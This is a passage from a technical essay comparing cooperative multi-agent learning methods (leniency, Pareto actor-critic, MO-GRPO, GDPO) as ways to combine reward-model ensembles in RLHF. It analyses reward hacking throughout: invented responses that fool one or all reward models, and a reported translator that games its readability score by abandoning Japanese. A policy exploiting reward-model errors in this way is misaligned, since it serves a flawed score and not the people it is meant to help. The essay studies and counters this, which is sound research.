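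The table adds LMRL2 and hysteretic Q-learning to Wei and Luke's comparison, again showing how often the players ended at the best joint action.

| Method | Climbing game, fixed rewards | Climbing game, partly random | Climbing game, fully random | Penalty game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMRL2 | 100% | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100% | 75% | 26% | 100% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100% | 28% | 39% | 100% |

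They tuned every method for each game, and the best θ for LMRL2 ranged from 10 to 10 million across the three Climbing games. With these values, the player reached the point of ignoring only half of its low rewards after about 1,200 to 3,900 choices, depending on the game. In a game where the trap lay in later rewards instead of immediate ones, LMRL2 succeeded in 94% of runs, while the other two methods always succeeded.

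The benefit of leniency also depends on the partner. When one lenient player faced a hysteretic partner in the ordinary Climbing game, the pair reached the best outcome in only 7 of 10,000 runs. Tolerance for A helps little if the partner has already given up on it. *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) models the dynamics of lenient learning with differential equations and maps which starting points lead to the optimal outcome and which to an inferior one.

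### Situations that never repeat

Temperatures fall only when the learner recognizes a situation it has met before. Palmer and Bloembergen faced the problem of recognizing repeated situations when they combined leniency with neural networks that took images of the task as input. Two agents had to carry an object to one of two drop zones. One zone always gave a reward of 0.8, and the other gave 1 on 60% of deliveries and 0.4 on the rest, an average of 0.76. Hysteretic agents learned to use the better zone in 42.5% of runs, and lenient agents did so in up to 100%.

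When the researchers added slight noise to every pixel, no image appeared twice, and lenient agents that kept a separate temperature for each exact image settled on the worse zone. Grouping similar images and giving each group one temperature restored the success rate to 97.5%. A language model's long responses also rarely repeat word for word, so a developer who kept a temperature for each response would need to group similar responses.

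Palmer and Bloembergen also lowered the temperatures of early steps more slowly than those of late ones, so that agents learned the later rewards before judging the steps that led to them. The same schedule would suit a policy whose good openings score badly because it can't yet continue them. A developer could forgive low scores on opening tokens for longer than on final ones, though no experiment has tested this.

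### Telling bad luck from a partner's mistake

A lenient learner ignores low rewards without knowing what caused them. Palmer and colleagues explain that lucky rewards therefore mislead the learner if it stays tolerant, but if it stops being tolerant, its partner's mistakes lower its estimate of the best action's value.

Their remedy, negative update intervals, relies on the size of the reward. For each action, the learner keeps a range of total rewards that it treats as the result of good coordination. The upper end is the highest reward so far. The lower end starts at the same value and falls slowly, but only after episodes whose reward is close to the highest. The learner trains on an episode only if its reward is no lower than either the lower end or a second limit, the average of the action's recent rewards minus one standard deviation. This works if the lowest reward from good coordination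 is higher than the penalty for a mismatch.

Negative update intervals were tested in a longer version of the Climbing game, in which two firefighters each fetch one of three tools and then fight a fire together. When the agents chose their tools out of each other's sight, lenient learners struggled with fully random rewards and had limited success once wandering civilians blocked some paths. Agents with negative update intervals mostly learned to choose the best pair of tools in all these versions.

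The method behaves unexpectedly on the example table if the developer draws one reward model at random for each score. "Good" has an average of 6.8 and a standard deviation of 2.4, so the second limit is 4.4, and the learner discards Model 5's mistaken 2 and values "good" at 8. For "fools one", the second limit is only 0.4, but the lower end of the range starts at Model 5's mistaken 10. If that lower end shrinks by 0.5% each time the 10 is drawn, the learner needs about 1,600 draws before it accepts the four correct 2s and the value can start to fall from 10 towards 3.6.

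The second limit amounts to a majority vote when a response receives only two different scores. If a share p of the models gives the lower score and the scores differ by g, the average is (1 − p)g above the lower score and the standard deviation is g√(p(1 − p)). The learner discards the lower score when the average exceeds it by more than one standard deviation, which happens when p is below one half. A developer with all five scores could apply this limit at once and avoid the slow start, but the method would fail whenever most of the models were wrong.

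### Ignoring the lowest scores

The coevolutionary form of leniency has a simpler counterpart for an ensemble, in which the developer ignores the m lowest of the five scores, averages the rest, and lowers m during training. Setting m = 0 gives the mean and m = 4 gives the maximum. The table adds an invented response, "fools two", which two models score at 10 and three at 2. The last column gives the average error of the combined score if the models' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ.

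| Scores ignored (m) | "Good" | "Plain" | "Fools one" | "Fools two" | Upward bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 5 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0.29σ |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4.67 | 7.33 | 0.55σ |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 0.83σ |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1.16σ |

Ignoring one to three scores still ranks "good" above "fools one", but ignoring four selects "fools one". If a response fools two models, ignoring three scores is enough to select it. "Fools all" scores 9 and ranks above "good" for every m.

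Ignoring one score helps "good" as much as possible, and ignoring more helps only the bad responses. Even ignoring one is unnecessary here, because the mean already ranks "good" above the other three responses in the table. Ignoring one score would matter if Model 5's error were large enough to pull the mean for "good" below the mean for "plain", for example if Model 5 gave "good" a score of −8.

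There is also little reason to ignore only low scores, because a reward model can err in either direction. In a team, a partner's mistake can only lower the reward when a player chooses its part of the best joint action, so it makes sense to treat low and high results differently. Dropping the highest reward model score as well as the lowest gives "good" 8, "plain" 5 and "fools one" 2, which are their true qualities.

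### Familiar and unfamiliar responses

Frozen reward models do not improve as teammates do, so any case for lowering m has to come from changes in the policy.

Early in training, the policy's responses still resemble those of the starting model, which are often close to the comparisons that the reward models learned from. The reward models' errors should be smallest then, so tolerance carries little risk. Later, as Hahami and colleagues warn, overoptimization can move the policy into regions unfamiliar to the reward models. The growing disagreement that Coste and colleagues measured during PPO is consistent with this. This pattern favors starting with a high m and lowering it. However, if the reward models are reliable early on, their low scores are usually right too, so there are fewer wrongly low scores to forgive.

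The argument also supports only a single schedule for all responses. A separate temperature for each response, or group of responses, would be highest for those the policy has rarely produced. These tend to be unfamiliar responses, on which reward models are least reliable, and a frozen ensemble never corrects its overestimates. A developer following the first argument could instead tie m to the policy's KL distance from the starting model and ignore fewer scores as that distance grows.

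A second difficulty is that the best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the reward and the starting model. If m falls to zero and training continues long enough, the policy should end up the same as if it had been trained on the mean alone. Temporary tolerance can help only if the final policy depends on the path training takes, for example because training on the mean alone would stall or stop too soon.

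### When an error helps or harms

The route can matter a great deal, as Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy gradient setting. A policy of this kind gives each response y a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, the logit changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − V],

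where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the policy's average reward. The effect of a wrong score therefore depends on the policy at that moment. An error on a very improbable response does little at first. Nor does it usually matter how far a bad response's score is below V, because the policy moves away from it in any case.

A mediocre response can cause more trouble if it is likely and scores above V, because its logit may then grow faster than that of a better but rarer response. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and the others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response and stagnated there, for longer when the best response was rarer at the start. When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy moved directly to the best one. They prove that this difference in training time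 can be arbitrarily large. The problem may be less severe when the two responses are similar, since learning one can then help the policy learn the other.

In the example table, "plain" can serve as the mediocre option. If the policy produces "plain" 60% of the time, "fools one" 35% and "good" 5%, the formula gives these initial rates of change.

| Reward | "Good" | "Plain" | "Fools one" |
|---|---|---|---|
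| Minimum | −0.09 | +0.72 | −0.63 |
| Mean (m = 0) | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.35 |
| m = 1 | +0.16 | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| m = 2 | +0.15 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| m = 3 | +0.13 | −0.30 | +0.18 |

Under the mean, "plain" initially gains on "good" even though "good" has the higher reward. Ignoring one or two scores makes "good" gain on "plain" instead. Ignoring three makes "fools one" grow fastest, although its reward is 6 and the reward for "good" is 8, so ranking the final rewards would not reveal this danger.

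The best argument for fading tolerance is that it helps most while "good" is rare. If the policy later gives "good" half the time, "plain" 40% and "fools one" 10%, training on the mean makes "good" more likely and "plain" less likely without any tolerance. By then, a hack that was too rare to matter at the start may have become common. Shang and colleagues prove that errors on improbable responses have a negligible effect, but their guarantee requires an initial probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Their analysis also assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

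They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. But they cite work by Sun and colleagues in which partial credit helped. On tasks that the starting policy almost never solved, partial credit followed by all-or-nothing rewards did better than all-or-nothing rewards throughout. This is the closest support so far for a reward that starts generous and becomes strict, but the rewards came from checkable rules, not an ensemble.

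### A test of fading tolerance

A developer would have to compare schedules by training policies on them, because ranking accuracy alone is not enough to choose one. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, using another reward model as the measure of true quality. Ordinary ranking accuracy poorly predicted which reward model would improve a policy most. A revised measure, which ignores wrong rankings when the worse response scores below the policy's average, was usually better, but its correlation with the improvement was still below 0.4.

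Coste and colleagues' design would suit this, since a gold model gives the true quality of every response. Each run would use five frozen reward models trained on noisy comparisons. The main run would lower m from 2 to 0 during PPO. Runs with m fixed at 0, 1 and 2 would show whether any tolerance helps. Another run would raise m from 0 to 2, which keeps the total tolerance the same and so isolates the effect of its timing. A final run would drop the highest and lowest scores throughout, to check whether this simpler rule does as well and makes fading unnecessary.

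Changing m also changes the size and spread of the rewards, which alters the effective strength of the KL penalty. The experiment should therefore compare gold scores at equal KL distances, over several random seeds. The researchers should repeat it with some starting policies that often produce good responses and others that rarely do. If Shang and colleagues' mechanism is at work, lowering m should beat raising it mainly when good responses are rare at the start, and the advantage should shrink as training continues with m at zero.

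Two more runs could test the argument about familiarity. Both would group similar responses. One would ignore more scores for rare groups, as LMRL2 would, and the other would ignore more for common groups. If reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar responses, the first run should show overoptimization sooner.

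## Pareto actor-critic and the assumption of a shared optimum

Distributed, hysteretic and lenient learners all change how much a bad outcome counts. Christianos and colleagues' Pareto actor-critic (Pareto-AC) instead has each agent assume, during training, that the others will do whatever is best for it. This assumption is reasonable only if the best outcome for one agent is also the best for the rest.

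### Games without conflict

Christianos and colleagues designed Pareto-AC for no-conflict games. If Gᵢ(π) is agent i's expected return when the team follows the joint policy π, a game has no conflict when

argmax Gᵢ(π) = argmax Gⱼ(π) for all agents i and j,

where argmax stands for the set of joint policies with the highest return. The agents may disagree about every other outcome. Common-payoff games always meet this condition, and so does the stag hunt, although its players sometimes receive different payoffs. Each cell below gives player 1's payoff first.

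| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players do best at (A, A), but (B, B) is also an equilibrium, and B is the safer choice. If player 2 chooses at random, A earns player 1 an average of 2 and B earns 2.5. The advantages of A and B are −0.25 and +0.25, so an ordinary policy gradient update makes B more likely. Player 2 has the same payoffs and also moves towards B, which makes A even less attractive. A is the better choice only if the partner plays A more than two thirds of the time.

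Pareto-AC rates each action by the partner's most helpful reply. That reply is A in both cases, so A is worth 4 and B is worth 3, whatever the partner currently does. The advantages become +0.5 and −0.5, and the first update favors A. Both players learn by the same rule, so both move towards A, and their assumption that the other will give the most helpful reply becomes correct.

### The critic and the actor

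Few games come with a payoff table that the agents can read, so Pareto-AC has to learn one. For each agent i, it trains a critic Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) that estimates the agent's return when the game is in state s, the agent takes action aᵢ and the others take actions a₋ᵢ. For each of the agent's own actions, the algorithm then finds the most helpful combination of the others' actions:

a⁺₋ᵢ = argmax Q(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over a₋ᵢ.

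The actor is the agent's policy. Its update changes the log-probability of aᵢ in proportion to

Q(s, aᵢ, a⁺₋ᵢ) − V(s),

where V(s) is a baseline that another network estimates. An ordinary actor-critic method would use the return that the team actually earned, which a teammate's blunder can lower. Pareto-AC uses the return that the critic predicts for a teammate who doesn't blunder.

The critic itself learns from what the team really did. After a reward r and a move to state s′, its estimate moves towards

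r + γ max Q(s′, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) over a₋ᵢ,

where aᵢ′ is the agent's own next action and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later rewards. The critic needs to see everyone's actions, but only during training. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations.

In the Climbing game, this procedure values the three rows at 11, 7 and 6, as distributed Q-learning does. The two methods should differ when rewards are random. Distributed Q-learning keeps the highest reward an action has ever earned, whereas a joint critic can average the rewards in each cell before taking the maximum. If (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, an accurate critic values that cell at 7 and still ranks A first.

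### Results in matrix games and grid worlds

Christianos and colleagues compared Pareto-AC with seven other algorithms. Only Pareto-AC reached a best equilibrium in all three of their larger matrix games (the penalty game, the two-player Climbing game and the three-player Climbing game). MAPPO reached a best equilibrium in the penalty game but an inferior outcome in both Climbing games.

They also tested all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two players and two actions. Pareto-AC solved all of them, while two standard algorithms failed to reliably solve three, all of which resemble the stag hunt. Only six of the 21 games test equilibrium selection, because the other 15 have a single equilibrium.

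Friends Q-learning, an older method that makes the same assumption about partners, also solved the 21 games and both Climbing games. It failed in the penalty game, which has two best equilibria, because its agents sometimes aimed at different ones and received −100. Pareto-AC avoided this because its policies converged to one of the two during training.

Sheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Negotiated Reasoning*, explain why expecting the best from a partner isn't always enough. In one of their examples, a team succeeds when one agent plays 0 and the other plays 1. Even if both agents know that the two arrangements are equally good, they fail half the time if each independently picks its action at random. Sheng and colleagues prove that a team avoids relative overgeneralization if each agent's model of the others matches their actual behavior once training has converged.

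Pareto-AC was tested on longer tasks in two grid worlds. In Boulder Push, two agents have to push a boulder together across an 8 × 8 grid. They earn 0.1 for each joint push and lose 0.1 when one pushes alone. Pareto-AC earned the highest returns, but its returns were negative during the first half of training because the agents kept attempting joint pushes that failed. In level-based foraging, agents earn 1 for collecting food together and lose 0.6 for a failed attempt. With two agents, only Pareto-AC and its variant for larger teams earned returns well above zero. With three agents, Pareto-AC came close to the maximum of 1, while MAPPO reached about 0.6.

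*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for another optimistic update. In its grid task, two agents can meet at a safer location or at a better one, where they risk a penalty of 10 if one strays. With exact value estimates, the optimistic update put most of the probability on the better location.

Pareto-AC becomes expensive as teams grow, because the maximum covers every combination of the others' actions. If each agent has four actions, one teammate has 4 possible replies, but nine teammates have 262,144 combinations. The variant for larger teams, PACDCG, approximates the joint value by a sum:

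Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ),

with one term for each agent and one for each pair. Ten agents with four actions each then need only 760 values per state, and an algorithm that passes messages between the agents' nodes in a graph searches for the best combination. The approximation fails when success depends on three agents at once, which probably explains why PACDCG missed the best equilibrium in the three-player Climbing game. It did learn two StarCraft tasks with seven and nine agents, but these tasks do not penalize failed coordination in the same way.

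### Real rewards and an overconfident critic

The critic's target contains its own maximum, and a maximum over uncertain estimates tends to be too high. With the target above, each overestimate becomes part of the next one. Christianos and colleagues therefore used N rewards from actual play before turning to the critic's estimate:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᴺ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γᴺ max Q(sₜ₊ₙ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over a₋ᵢ,

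where the step number t + n in the subscripts means N steps after t.

They tried N = 1, 2, 5 and 10 in two-agent foraging, where the highest possible discounted return was about 0.9 to 1.0. With N = 1, the critic's estimates were far too high in the early and middle stages of training, and the agents ended with clearly lower returns. With the other three values, the estimates stayed close to the returns the agents earned, and the agents nearly solved the task.

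A longer run of real rewards has a drawback in principle. The rewards reflect what the teammates actually did, including their mistakes, so a very large N turns the critic into an ordinary one. The actor still assumes the most helpful reply, but a more cautious critic estimates that reply's value. Christianos and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't justify the mixture, which they adopted because it worked.

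### If a teammate picks the reward model

In the first reading of the ensemble as a team, a teammate picks the reward model that scores the policy's response. The developer can read all five scores, so there is no need for a joint critic or the exponential computation it requires.

If the policy can choose "good", "plain" or "fools one", the game has two kinds of pure equilibrium. "Good" scored by any of Models 1 to 4 has a payoff of 8, and "fools one" scored by Model 5 has a payoff of 10. Pareto-AC assumes the most favorable scorer for each response, so it correctly selects the equilibrium with the higher payoff, even though "fools one" is the hack.

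A learner that expects a random scorer instead chooses "good" based on the mean scores. The pair then stays at a payoff of 8 and misses the 10. Pareto-AC was built to prevent this kind of failure, but here the failure leads to the best response in the table.

If the policy can also choose "fools all", "good" is no longer part of any pure equilibrium. Under Models 1 to 4, the policy gains one point by switching from "good" to "fools all", and under Model 5 it gains eight by switching to "fools one". The policy therefore exploits an error in every pure equilibrium of the full table, so no method of choosing among them can select "good".

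The assumption about the partner also loses its justification. In the stag hunt, the partner is learning too, and it moves to (A, A) because its payoff is higher there. Frozen reward models don't change, and the people who eventually read a response won't judge it by whichever of five models scored it highest, so the match between assumed and actual behaviour that Sheng and colleagues require never occurs.

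### If each reward model is a player

If each reward model is instead a player whose payoff is its own score, Model 5 scores "fools one" highest and the other four score "good" highest. The no-conflict condition fails, so there is no shared optimum for Pareto-AC to find.

If "fools all" replaces "fools one", all five models give their highest score, 9, to the same response. The condition now holds, because it requires only that the players' payoffs peak at the same outcome, but this shared optimum has a true quality of 3, the lowest of the three responses.

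Pareto-AC would add little even if the models shared an optimum and that optimum were correct. If all five models rank the same response first, a developer who only wants that response can maximize any one of the scores and ignore the other four. The ensemble is useful when the models rank different responses first, and in those cases the no-conflict condition fails.

A KL penalty makes the condition stricter. Each model then has a single best policy, which depends on all of its scores. Two models share that policy only if their scores for a prompt differ by the same amount for every response. Models 1 and 5 both score "fools all" highest, but their best policies differ. With a penalty weight of 1 and equal starting probabilities for "good", "plain" and "fools all", Model 1's best policy gives "fools all" 72% and "good" 27%, while Model 5's gives "fools all" 98% and "good" almost nothing.

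*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) goes beyond no-conflict games to games with opposed interests. It aims for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deviating from its recommendation. This solution does not carry over to a reward model ensemble, because only the policy acts and the signal would have nothing to recommend to the reward models.

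### One policy has nobody to coordinate with

Developers rarely set up either of these games. They usually combine the scores into one reward and train one policy on it, so the policy has no other agent to coordinate with. Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that with a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is an optimal policy.

Garrido-Merchán's contrasting example has two agents who each choose 0 or 1. They receive 0 if both choose 0, a large prize K if both choose 1, and a penalty if they differ. When both choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so a team can get stuck there however large K is. A single agent in control of both choices would pick (1, 1). Garrido-Merchán describes leniency, hysteresis and distributed Q-learning as devices for selecting an equilibrium. A single agent doesn't need them because it has no inferior equilibrium to avoid.

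Training with a KL penalty has a unique optimum, as *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also notes, so ties are impossible. If "good", "plain" and "fools one" start with equal probabilities, the target under the mean reward and a penalty weight of 1 is always 83% "good", 14% "plain" and 3% "fools one". Pareto-AC's maximum would move that target only by changing the reward, and the change would be for the worse.

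This objection concerns where training should end, but a policy gradient can take a long time to get there. Shang and colleagues showed how long a policy can stay on a mediocre response. An early token can also look bad because the policy chooses the later tokens poorly. But the policy sees the earlier tokens before it chooses the later ones, whereas players of the Climbing game choose without seeing each other's actions. The policy can therefore learn to continue an ambitious opening well, provided that it still tries that opening often enough.

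Pareto-AC would speed this up by valuing each opening at its best possible continuation. In the earlier example, the ambitious opening would count as 9 instead of its current average of 3.4, and the cautious one as 5. However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token continuations, which is too many to score. A search for the highest-scoring one would also favor continuations that the reward model overrates.

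### Checking whether the best responses coincide

The no-conflict condition is still useful as a diagnostic. A developer can sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy, find the response that each reward model scores highest, and count how often these coincide. This takes little extra compute, since the scores are needed for training anyway. Optimization depends mostly on the highest-scoring responses, and this count can show disagreement about them that an average correlation can hide.

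*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar check on ten leading reward models. Each model scored more than 7,000 things, people and concepts as answers to a question about which was the greatest ever. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. Others ranked "Compassion", "Imagination", "Sports bra" or the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. Fewer than a quarter of the pairs of models had the same top answer, although the average rank correlation between models was 0.55. Their average correlation with the votes of internet users was only 0.29.

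The base model, whose influence Christian and colleagues traced in their follow-up, also affects which words score highest. Among the ten highest-scoring words for reward models built on Gemma, an average of five concerned love and relationships, and none concerned freedom or achievement. For those built on Llama, an average of 3.67 concerned love and relationships, and 2.33 concerned freedom or achievement.

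Agreement on a favorite is also hard to interpret because individual models' favorites are often wrong. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, even the strongest reward model picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time. Suppose five models each have this accuracy and spread their mistakes evenly over the other three responses. If their choices were independent, all five would agree on only about 3% of prompts, but they would be right in 99% of those cases. If they were copies of one another, they would always agree and would be right 49% of the time. A developer cannot tell from the agreement rate alone how independent the models are, because easy prompts also raise the rate.

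When the models have different favorites for a prompt, either some model is wrong or the models measure different things, so the prompt is a good candidate for human labels. Prompts on which all the models agree also need checking, because the models can share an error. A developer could send annotators a random sample of these prompts, each with the shared favorite and an ordinary response. That comparison would expose the error in the case of "fools all".

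### What could stand in for real reward

In foraging, the agents' real rewards corrected the critic because they were what the agents were meant to maximize. A frozen reward model provides no such correction. Using the complete response's score instead of a critic's estimate removes the critic's errors but not the reward model's, so "Fools all" would still receive a 9.

Trusted labels on a small share of prompts are a closer substitute. Frankel and colleagues combine them with abundant scores from a less reliable source, which they call the teacher. On the labelled prompts, they compute one gradient from the trusted labels, g_true, and one from the teacher's scores, g_teacher. On many other prompts they compute g_extra from the teacher's scores alone. The policy's update then uses

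g_teacher + a(g_true − g_teacher) + b(g_extra − g_teacher).

The last difference averages zero, so b affects only the noise. The weight a has a role similar to N in Pareto-AC. At a = 1, the trusted labels remove the teacher's bias completely but the update is noisy, since there are few of them. At a = 0, the bias remains in full. If other prompts are plentiful, the best compromise is

a = B²/(B² + S/n),

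where B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of trusted labels, and S is the variance in a single trusted gradient that the teacher's gradient can't account for. If B² is a hundredth of S, the best a is 0.5 with 100 labels and 0.9 with 900.

They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with GRPO. A teacher reward model scored responses to all the prompts, and a program also checked the answers to some of them. Accuracy reached 72.1% when the program checked 5% of the prompts and 75.2% when it checked 30%. A method that always removes the bias completely scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. On the checked prompts, the program and the reward model scored the same fresh responses from the current policy. This matters for reward hacking because the correction can respond to a new exploit once the policy starts using it on those prompts.

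The method also did better than its rivals at training reward models, but part of its advantage may come from something other than the teacher's information about preferences. With a randomly initialized teacher that agreed with people half the time, which is no better than chance, accuracy still rose from 66% with trusted labels alone to 71%. The experiments used one teacher at a time, but an ensemble's mean could take the teacher's place, and the trusted labels would then correct errors that all members share.

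Developers can instead collect new comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that this reduced overoptimization from round to round, but the gains shrank after three rounds and a little overoptimization remained after four.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and Ishida (2025) retrain the reward model without collecting new labels. They give more weight to the old comparisons whose responses resemble what the policy now produces. This improved the final policy on summarization and chatbot tasks. But the method adds no new judgments, so if none of the old comparisons involves a response like "fools all", reweighting them gives the reward model no evidence against it.

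## Reward models that measure different things

Reward models that measure different goals can rank the same responses differently without any of them being wrong. In an example from *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a user asks for a senator's home address. A response that gives an address scores 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while a refusal scores −0.46 and 15.13. More data or more reward models would not remove this conflict. The developer has to decide how much weight to give each goal, and the training algorithm can distort that weighting.

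### A translator that stopped writing Japanese

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward, BLEURT, measures accuracy, and the other measures readability. The researchers first added the two rewards and trained with ordinary GRPO.

Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese characters. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for Japanese readability and 0.57 for accuracy. A Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy. The English output has the higher sum, maximum and minimum, so all three rules would select it.

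The policy neglected accuracy because the readability scores varied more from response to response. Suppose that two rewards, R₁ and R₂, have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ across the responses to a prompt, and a correlation of ρ. GRPO subtracts the average from the sum s = R₁ + R₂ and divides by the sum's standard deviation, σ_s. The correlation between R₁ and the resulting advantage is

(σ₁² + ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁σ_s) = (σ₁ + ρσ₂)/σ_s.

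If the rewards are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ_s is √26. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second.

The first reward may even fall. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, consider a small training step that multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηs) and rescales. For small η, this factor is about 1 + ηs, so the average of R₁ changes by about

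η × Cov(R₁, s) = ησ₁(σ₁ + ρσ₂).

With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the first reward falls whenever the correlation is below −0.2, while the second still rises.

### Normalizing each reward separately

MO-GRPO computes an advantage for each reward and then adds them:

A = (R₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + (R₂ − mean₂)/σ₂.

If the rewards are uncorrelated, each now has a correlation of 1/√2, or 0.71, with A. Using A in place of s in Lu and Jiang's formula changes the average of R₁ by ησ₁(1 + ρ), which is never negative. A small enough step therefore lowers neither reward on that prompt. This does not hold for three rewards, because two that are correlated with each other can outweigh the third.

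The table shows the results for Llama. GPT-4o-mini compared each policy's translations with the base model's.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO on the summed rewards | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO also had higher win rates than GRPO with two other base models. Its gains on the two rewards alone are too small to explain a 68.8% win rate. Part of the explanation may be that the base model sometimes answered in the wrong language. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 14.7% of the base model's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

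Giving both rewards equal influence does not correct a faulty one. When Ichihara and colleagues changed the readability score to heavily penalize text in the wrong language, GRPO's win rate in the Chinese experiment rose from 33.2% to 71.5%. MO-GRPO reached 71.7% without the penalty and 74.0% with it, so most of its advantage over GRPO came from limiting the damage from the flawed score. The researchers warn that equal weights can be a mistake if the reward models differ in reliability or the goals differ in importance.

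Giving opposed rewards equal influence can also mean little progress on either. In another test, one reward model tended to prefer long responses, and a second reward favored responses close to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's score on the first from 5.26 to 5.56 but lowered its score on the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO raised the first score only to 5.28 and kept the second at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for opposed rewards, but a developer willing to accept longer responses would disagree.

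Separate normalization can also amplify noise. If one of eight responses scores 0.98 for harmlessness and the others score 0.99, the lowest gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0 and the others 1. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in such an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed means and standard deviations estimated from older data, which prevented reward hacking nearly as well. Fixed values would avoid magnifying tiny differences within one group, though they can become outdated when the prompts change.

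### Differences that disappear after summation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) identifies a second problem with adding rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a policy writes two responses to a prompt, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If their totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the better response meets both goals instead of one, but the advantages are the same because GRPO divides by the spread of the totals.

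GDPO normalizes each reward before adding them together, as MO-GRPO does. Totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and +1.41. GDPO then normalizes the summed advantages over the whole batch of prompts, which keeps their size stable as the developer adds rewards. Normalizing them within each prompt instead would erase the difference between the two cases.

If all the responses to a prompt have the same total reward, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO. The same is true under GDPO with two equally weighted rewards, because one reward rises exactly as the other falls and the two advantages cancel. (They also cancel in one case where Liu and colleagues say otherwise.) With a third reward, GDPO can give the responses different advantages. For example, if two of four responses meet only the first goal, one meets only the second and one meets only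 the third, GDPO gives the first two an advantage of −0.13 and the others +0.13. It favors the rarer successes, whether or not the developer cares more about those goals.

The table compares the two methods on three tasks. AIME is a mathematics competition, and a response is too long if it exceeds 4,000 tokens.

| Task and model size | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
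| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, 7 billion | Tests passed | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| | Programs with errors | 3.9% | 2.5% |

The AIME gains are relative to GRPO. Before training, the two models had accuracies of 29.8% and 55.4%, but most of their responses were too long. GDPO therefore shortened the responses and lost less accuracy than GRPO did. On some other mathematics benchmarks, GRPO did slightly better with the larger models.

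An independent comparison found a smaller difference. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes on seven rewards. The average pass rates of GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. Their own method beat GDPO by 1.0 to 2.6 points. It keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, so it adjusts the size of the update for each prompt without changing the weights the developer chose. Giving rewards equal influence may matter less when they already have similar scales, as these did.

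GDPO has also worked with continuous rewards. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) used it to train image captioning models on correctness, completeness and language quality. An earlier model, trained mainly to make captions useful for answering questions, gained 12.6 points on that measure over its base model but lost 16.6 on a test of which captions judges prefer. Its captions were also three times as long. Training the same base model on all three rewards gained 5.0 points on the first measure and 30.2 on the second.

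### Many acceptable policies

Normalization controls how much influence each reward has, but it doesn't determine the best balance between them. As an example with invented scores, suppose a translation policy has to settle on one of four styles.

| Style | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 3 | 4 |
| Literal | 9 | 1 |
| Faithful | 8 | 5 |
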